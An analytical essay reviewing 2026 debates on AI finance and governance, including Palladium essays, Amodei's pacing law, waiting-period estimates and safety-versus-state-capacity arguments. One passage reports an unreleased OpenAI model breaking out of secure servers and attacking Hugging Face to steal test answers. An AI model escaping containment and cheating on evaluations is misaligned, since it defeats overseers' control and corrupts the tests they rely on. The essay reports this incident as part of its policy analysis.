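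The fall on 4 December looks more relevant. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that the main index of chip shares dropped 6.4 percent a day after passing 10,000 points. 每日经济新闻 names OpenAI's disappointing revenue as the trigger. However, Nvidia had also just disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 percent to a record. Investors seem to have doubted OpenAI and its suppliers more than AI in general. That is closer to Painter's worry than to Rosenbauer's, since Painter worries that one customer's forecast can hurt everyone who has built for it. Rosenbauer could still be right about the 2030s, because revenue would have to keep pace with the cost of each new generation of factories.

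### The Moon as a data centre

Shams (2025), in *The Moon Should Be a Computer*, expects demand for compute to grow until the Earth cannot absorb the heat that computing produces. Shams, an AI engineer at Google, reasons that AI will need far more compute as it takes on longer jobs. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a hundred-step task just over a third of the time, and Shams expects extra compute to make such systems more accurate.

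Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Shams estimates that waste heat from human activity already warms the planet about 2 percent as much as the greenhouse effect does, and that a hundredfold increase in energy use would start to make the planet uninhabitable. At the old rate of growth, that increase would take around 200 years. If AI makes energy use double every decade, it would take about 66 years.

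Shams also calculates that ten million times today's AI compute would warm the Earth by at least 5°C, even if chips become more efficient. In this estimate, AI chips use about 0.1 percent of the world's energy. With present chips, ten million times as much compute would need 10,000 times the energy people now use. Chips would have to become a hundred times more efficient to bring that down to the hundredfold limit.

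Shams's solution is to send robots to the Moon to make chips from its silicon and cover half the surface with processors and solar panels. Shams says this could support a billion times the compute of Colossus, a cluster in Memphis that draws 150 megawatts, or a trillion times with better chips. The first figure is too high. A billion such clusters would use more than eleven times all the sunlight that reaches the Moon. If panels on half the surface turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they could run fewer than nine million clusters. Nuclear power would not make a billion possible, because the Moon's surface would have to average about 240°C to radiate the heat they produced.

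Elon Musk has a related plan for AI computers in orbit, with some parts made in factories on the Moon. Handmer (2026) points out that very few products made in space can be sold on Earth at a profit, and the main ones, observation and communication, reach customers by radio. A model's answers could travel the same way, so computing has a better chance of making a profit than most space industries. But Painter's $1.5 trillion is due by 2028, before heat becomes a problem later this century.

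### The state as an investor

Private investors rarely pay for the first example of an expensive new technology. In *Why America Needs a Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Clark (2025) argues that the government should help through a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments owned by the state. President Trump ordered officials to plan one in February 2025. Clark wants the fund to rebuild infrastructure, support major advances in technology, get the government better terms in large deals, and make money. It could buy minority stakes in companies that build on publicly funded research. Clark does not propose buying data centres, but they would fit these goals, and Clark mentions America's narrow lead in AI as a reason to act.

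The federal government owed more than $36 trillion at the time. Clark replies that borrowing to invest makes sense if the return is higher than the interest. A fund that borrowed $100 billion at 4 percent and earned 7 percent would gain $3 billion a year. The economist Tyler Cowen objects that if private investors would have made the same investment, the fund has only taken their profit. Clark answers that a government can make possible investments that private investors could not make alone, and may accept a lower return for the sake of security. If Painter is right that private money cannot easily be invested in data centres, then data centres are a better use of the fund than TikTok, which Trump suggested. But if the obstacle is a lack of standard contracts, public money would not remove it.

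The Economist's *An American sovereign wealth fund is a risky idea* finds the breadth of support for the proposal worrying. The finance scholar Veljko Fotak, quoted in University at Buffalo's *US sovereign wealth fund is latest grand political idea* (2024), thinks the hard part would be "keeping it alive when power changes hands". Clark wants an independent board with long, staggered terms and managers who can get rich if they succeed, but admits that nobody can fully separate such a fund from politics. Keeping politics out would be harder with chips than with roads or power lines, because the fund would have to decide every few years whether to replace the chips.

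### Rescue and the military exception

A government that owned part of a lab would find it hard to let the lab fail. *Industrial Greatness Requires Economic Depressions* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that governments should let big companies fail, because bankruptcy frees their engineers, machines and buildings for better-run firms. After the 2008 crash, the Treasury lent General Motors $50 billion and saved about three-quarters of its American jobs. In 2024, electric vehicles were only 4.2 percent of GM's sales, and the company closed its self-driving taxi business. Younger companies without such a bailout were making the main advances.

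Landau-Taylor also observes that the years from about 1850 to 1945 had both the worst depressions and the fastest technological progress. This is weaker evidence because, as Landau-Taylor accepts, excitement about new technology can itself cause a crash. That could explain much of the pattern even if the crashes did nothing for progress.

Landau-Taylor does want the state to support new industries, basic research and markets as a whole. Painter's standard contracts would qualify, and so would Clark's fund if it invested in new companies. Francis's guarantees for existing labs look much more like the GM loan, though the labs' military importance might justify an exception.

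Landau-Taylor makes no such exception, and the essay's example of Boeing is an argument against one. The essay treats Boeing as a failing company that Washington will not let die, but Boeing is also a major military contractor, so a military exception would protect it. The armed forces need good models, but not from any particular company. If OpenAI failed, other American labs could hire its researchers and rent its data centres.

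The exception is more persuasive if cheap Chinese models ruin all the American labs at once. Landau-Taylor assumes that a better firm will take over what a bankrupt one leaves behind, but in that case there might be no American firm to do it. The chips would also lose value while unsold, unlike the fibre-optic cable from before the dot-com crash, which Painter notes stayed useful for decades. Still, the government could protect its supply without promising to save any company, by ordering military models through open competition and paying enough to cover their training costs. A lab that built poor models would lose the contract, as long as another lab could still bid.

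## Whether governments can handle AI, and the dispute with safety advocates

An open competition for military models works only if officials can tell a good model from a bad one. Palladium had published a gloomier view of officials in January 2025. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that campaigners against superintelligence, AI that can outthink people at everything, had already sped up the technology once by convincing entrepreneurs of its power, and were about to do so again by convincing governments. The campaigners have no agreed name for themselves, and Landau-Taylor apologises for using their opponents' word, "doomers".

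The essay makes a historical claim, a prediction about Washington, and a complaint that the campaigners have no workable plan. The historical claim is the strongest of the three.

### How warnings about AI helped to build it

In Landau-Taylor's account, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his followers spent years arguing that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, and some of the people they persuaded set out to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by Yudkowsky's admirers, and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder close to the movement, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI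 in 2021, citing safety, and soon took $500 million from FTX, whose chief executive was one of the movement's largest donors. From 2015 the movement's leaders also openly encouraged talented people to work at the labs.

Landau-Taylor says all this was foreseeable. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two of the movement's leaders whether their campaign might inspire the research they feared. Both thought it plausible but did not explain why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

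Safety advocates who discussed the essay online disputed much of it but mostly accepted this history. Anthropic's chief executive also concedes part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a careful company can pull its competitors towards better practices, most effectively when it is ahead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". It is much harder to say how long AI would have taken without the movement, because Google had its own large AI group, whose researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Early money from worried donors probably brought the technology forward, but nobody can measure by how much.

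### Whether the state takes over

Landau-Taylor expects officials to react as the entrepreneurs did. If campaigners persuade Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, it will develop the technology for the armed forces, as it has done "every time" in the past hundred years, rather than regulate it to a halt. It will probably use the same researchers.

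"Every time" is too strong, because the United States developed biological weapons from 1943 and gave them up in 1969. Nuclear energy fits the argument better. Activists obstructed power stations for decades while the government kept its bombs, so a campaign can restrict a technology's civilian use without restricting its military use.

By 2026 the campaigners' ideas had reached the White House. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) proclaimed an "Era of Super Intelligence".

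The government's actions were milder than its language. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls a sharp change from racing China without guardrails. In June Trump signed an order for officials to review the strongest models. A draft gave them 90 days, but the final version gave them 30 after companies and investors objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That month the Commerce Department also restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September six AI companies joined Trump in signing an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Robles's *White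 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vance presented it as an alternative to regulation.

So far, Landau-Taylor is right that governments would want AI but wrong about how they would get it. The armed forces bought it from companies that went on doing the research. Washington left the labs in private hands and asked to see their models early, a possibility the essay ignores. The safety campaigners may also have mattered less than Landau-Taylor supposes. Officials had resisted years of argument, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change of policy to models that find security flaws with extraordinary speed, beginning with Mythos.

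The best evidence for Landau-Taylor's mechanism is Francis's argument in Palladium. Francis accepts that recursive self-improvement could give one country a permanent lead, and concludes that the government should pay for training and keep the full models. Because Francis fears China more than extinction, the campaigners' account of AI's power becomes an argument for the kind of programme Landau-Taylor predicted.

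Some politicians have drawn the opposite conclusion. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill shows that a legislator can believe the warnings and want to stop development. But Landau-Taylor's prediction is about what the government does, and the bill has not become law.

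### What extra time would be for

Landau-Taylor objects to the safety advocates' strategy because they agree only on slowing AI development and cannot say why society would handle superintelligence better in 2032 than in 2027. Landau-Taylor argues that American government is getting worse, and that an Eisenhower administration would have managed the technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. Since nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, a delay could easily push it into a period of less competent government. Landau-Taylor would rather repair institutions generally, which would help whenever superintelligence arrived.

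Critics replied that this mistakes the purpose of delay. Most of them want time for technical research on alignment, which accumulates even if institutions decay. As an invented example, suppose that a good outcome requires both a working alignment method and a government able to insist on it, and that the two are independent. If their chances today are 30 and 60 percent, the chance of both is 18 percent. Suppose that after five years of delay the chance of a capable government has fallen to 45 percent. If research has raised the chance of a working method to 50 percent, the combined chance is 22.5 percent, and the delay was worthwhile. If research has raised it only to 35 percent, the combined chance is just under 16 percent, and the delay did harm. Landau-Taylor gives reasons to expect government to decline but hardly discusses alignment research. Some critics were themselves pessimistic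 about that research, and one doubted that even a century would be enough.

Another reply was that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller accidents first, and slower progress would leave more time to learn from them. One such accident happened in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's secure servers and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test it was taking. Days later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments must lay this groundwork in advance or fall back on much worse methods later. The accident got attention, but learning from it would take more than that, and the tools the letter asked for did not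 yet exist.

The essay's confident claim that superintelligence is not known to be near has held up poorly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cited an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI. All of them now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. Landau-Taylor could point out that these forecasters had not predicted this either, but their mistake was to expect too little progress. An early date would not necessarily persuade Landau-Taylor to support delay, because Landau-Taylor argues that if superintelligence had to come during the present decline, it would be better for it to come sooner, before things get worse.

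### What the proposals of 2026 would achieve

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

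Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate also leaves out whatever the extra safety staff accomplish in those six weeks.

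Waiting periods would do more, because they would apply to one model after another. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for the first two milestones. The median estimates for the third are from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
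|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 60-day wait for each model therefore delays a lab by little more than 120 days in total, however many models it trains, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of models and finds 14 days absurdly short. Even if all research stopped during each of those waits, the total would be 84 days. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped pacing would provide "an extra year or two". These estimates suggest that the waiting periods would not add that much time, although both sets of estimates rely on the same group's model of AI progress and so don't independently confirm each other.

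Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure. Labs would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the disclosures, and no lab could use more than 15 percent of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 64 percent now in their example. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they say is probably too little.

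The AI Futures Project, which published that plan, therefore wants to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American labs would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, have drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Much of the draft concerns verification, because the parties would not trust one another.

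These plans answer the charge that nobody can say how a slowdown would work, but not the charge that the campaigners disagree, since Amodei opposes the pause that the AI Futures Project wants. Whether any of the plans is workable depends on governments. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is sympathetic to restraint but pessimistic about achieving it, especially between countries. The June order supports that pessimism. Washington had abolished its earlier safety review 17 months before, and lobbying cut the time allowed for the new one by two-thirds.

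### Climate limits and AI thresholds

Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer at Florida Atlantic University, worries that safety advocates will succeed. Her "Frontier Panic", which Palladium published two days after the employees' letter, argues that AI has replaced climate change as the imagined end of the world, and that the same habits of government have carried over.

The Earth scientist Johan Rockström proposed limits for processes such as climate change that together mark out "a safe operating space for humanity". He likened humanity to a man at the edge of Victoria Falls, with a fence upstream to keep him back. Wakefield compares this fence to the AI labs' capability thresholds. A lab decides in advance that a model able to help make a biological weapon, for example, needs stronger safeguards, and then tests each new model for that ability. In both cases, experts say that catastrophe lies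 beyond a limit, claim the authority to monitor that limit, and ask everyone else to slow down.

Wakefield also traces how "frontier model" changed from a comparative term into a legal and moral one. In July 2023 an influential paper defined frontier AI by its possible danger to public safety, and four large companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. Two months later the British government renamed its AI taskforce to match. Wakefield thinks a frontier should be a place where people try things. The American West combined federal support, such as land grants and railways, with freedom to experiment, and Wakefield wants the same for people who tinker with open models. Francis's plan to give the public weakened models would end that freedom for the sake of national power.

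None of this shows whether the danger is real, because people can respond in the same way to true and false alarms. Climate change is also a poor example of a false alarm, since the planet has measurably warmed by more than a degree. Wakefield grants that AI carries real risks and opens with an actual attack on Hugging Face. The comparison is more useful for considering who decides where to set limits. Rockström's team put the limit for carbon dioxide at the cautious end of the range where they thought serious danger began. That was partly a judgement about how much risk to accept, and people who accept the science can dispute it.

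AI thresholds leave even more to judgement. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and have a well-tested theory of what it does. A lab measures a model's score on a test that the lab often designed, and has to infer from the score what criminals or the model itself might do. Wakefield could fairly ask for outside scrutiny of those inferences. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both support outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, which would provide some of that scrutiny.

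Zimmerman (2026) takes a calmer view of the same fear in an August essay for Palladium. Stories of inventions that bring disaster, such as Icarus's wings, are thousands of years old. Zimmerman accepts that each technology opens some paths and closes others, but insists that its purposes come from people, who choose what to build and how far to take it. But the age of a fear is no evidence against it, and people don't all choose together. Each lab might prefer to go slower and still race because the others do. To choose together, they would need an enforceable agreement, which again requires a capable state.

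### Where Palladium's writers and safety writers differ

Some safety-focused policy writing does not assume that states will cooperate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, if any state comes close to an AI monopoly, and want states to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and to build up domestic chip manufacturing.

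In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of liberty as a narrow corridor between a state that dominates society and one too weak to govern. AGI could push a country out of that corridor if officials used it to watch and control everyone, or if private groups used it to outmatch the officials. They recommend technical safeguards, adaptable rules, and agencies in which people still supervise the machines.

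| Writers | Main danger | Who should act | What governments would have to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau-Taylor | Declining institutions, and a military AI programme | People who can repair institutions | Recover their general competence |
| Francis | A permanent Chinese lead | The US government | Choose and finance training runs |
| Wakefield | Restrictions that stifle experiment | Independent developers and users, with state support | Support a technology without managing it closely |
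| Amodei | Misuse and loss of control | Labs now, Congress soon | Judge models and block dangerous ones |
| Scher and colleagues | Extinction, war or misuse from premature superintelligence | The United States and China together | Verify each other's compliance |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A destabilising bid for monopoly, terrorism, loss of control | Rival states | Detect and deter dangerous projects without starting a war |
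| Bullock, Hammond and Krier | A state too strong or too weak | Public agencies | Use AI and remain accountable |

Palladium's writers and the "doomers" the magazine criticises do not divide neatly into two camps. Landau-Taylor names the Center for AI Safety among the groups whose lobbying could bring about a military AI programme, but Hendrycks, its director, warns in a strategy written with Schmidt and Wang that such a programme would invite attack. The warning also applies to Francis's scenario, in which the leading country uses cyber weapons to hold back the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the others to strike first, before the lead becomes decisive. Their proposed chip controls resemble what Tallinn suggested in Palladium in 2019.

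The sharper disagreement is about the government's competence. Landau-Taylor treats the decline of American government as a reason to distrust any plan that relies on it. Safety writers also recognise the problem. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Lifland admits that officials with the power to block models would have to make contested judgements and would make serious mistakes, but prefers them to companies that profit from the models they assess. This position is stronger than one that assumes the state is competent. To rebut it, Landau-Taylor would have to show that officials are worse than the labs, but never compares the two.

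Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AI may itself change what governments can do, a possibility Landau-Taylor leaves out. The records of the Eisenhower, Obama and Biden administrations are therefore not enough to predict how competent governments will be. A better-equipped state might run a careful safety review, but it might also become the instrument of control that Palladium's podcast summary warned of in 2020.

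The two groups also argue from different evidence. Palladium's essayists prefer historical examples, such as the railways, General Motors, the American frontier and the atomic bomb. These show how real institutions behave, but writers can pick the ones that fit their argument, and AI may be unlike all of them. Safety writers rely more on tests, incidents and forecasts, which address AI directly but depend on assumptions that nobody has yet been able to check. Both groups would benefit from records of how officials handle actual models. The June order should produce some, but the administration reportedly declined in August to publish the voluntary framework that the order required, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.
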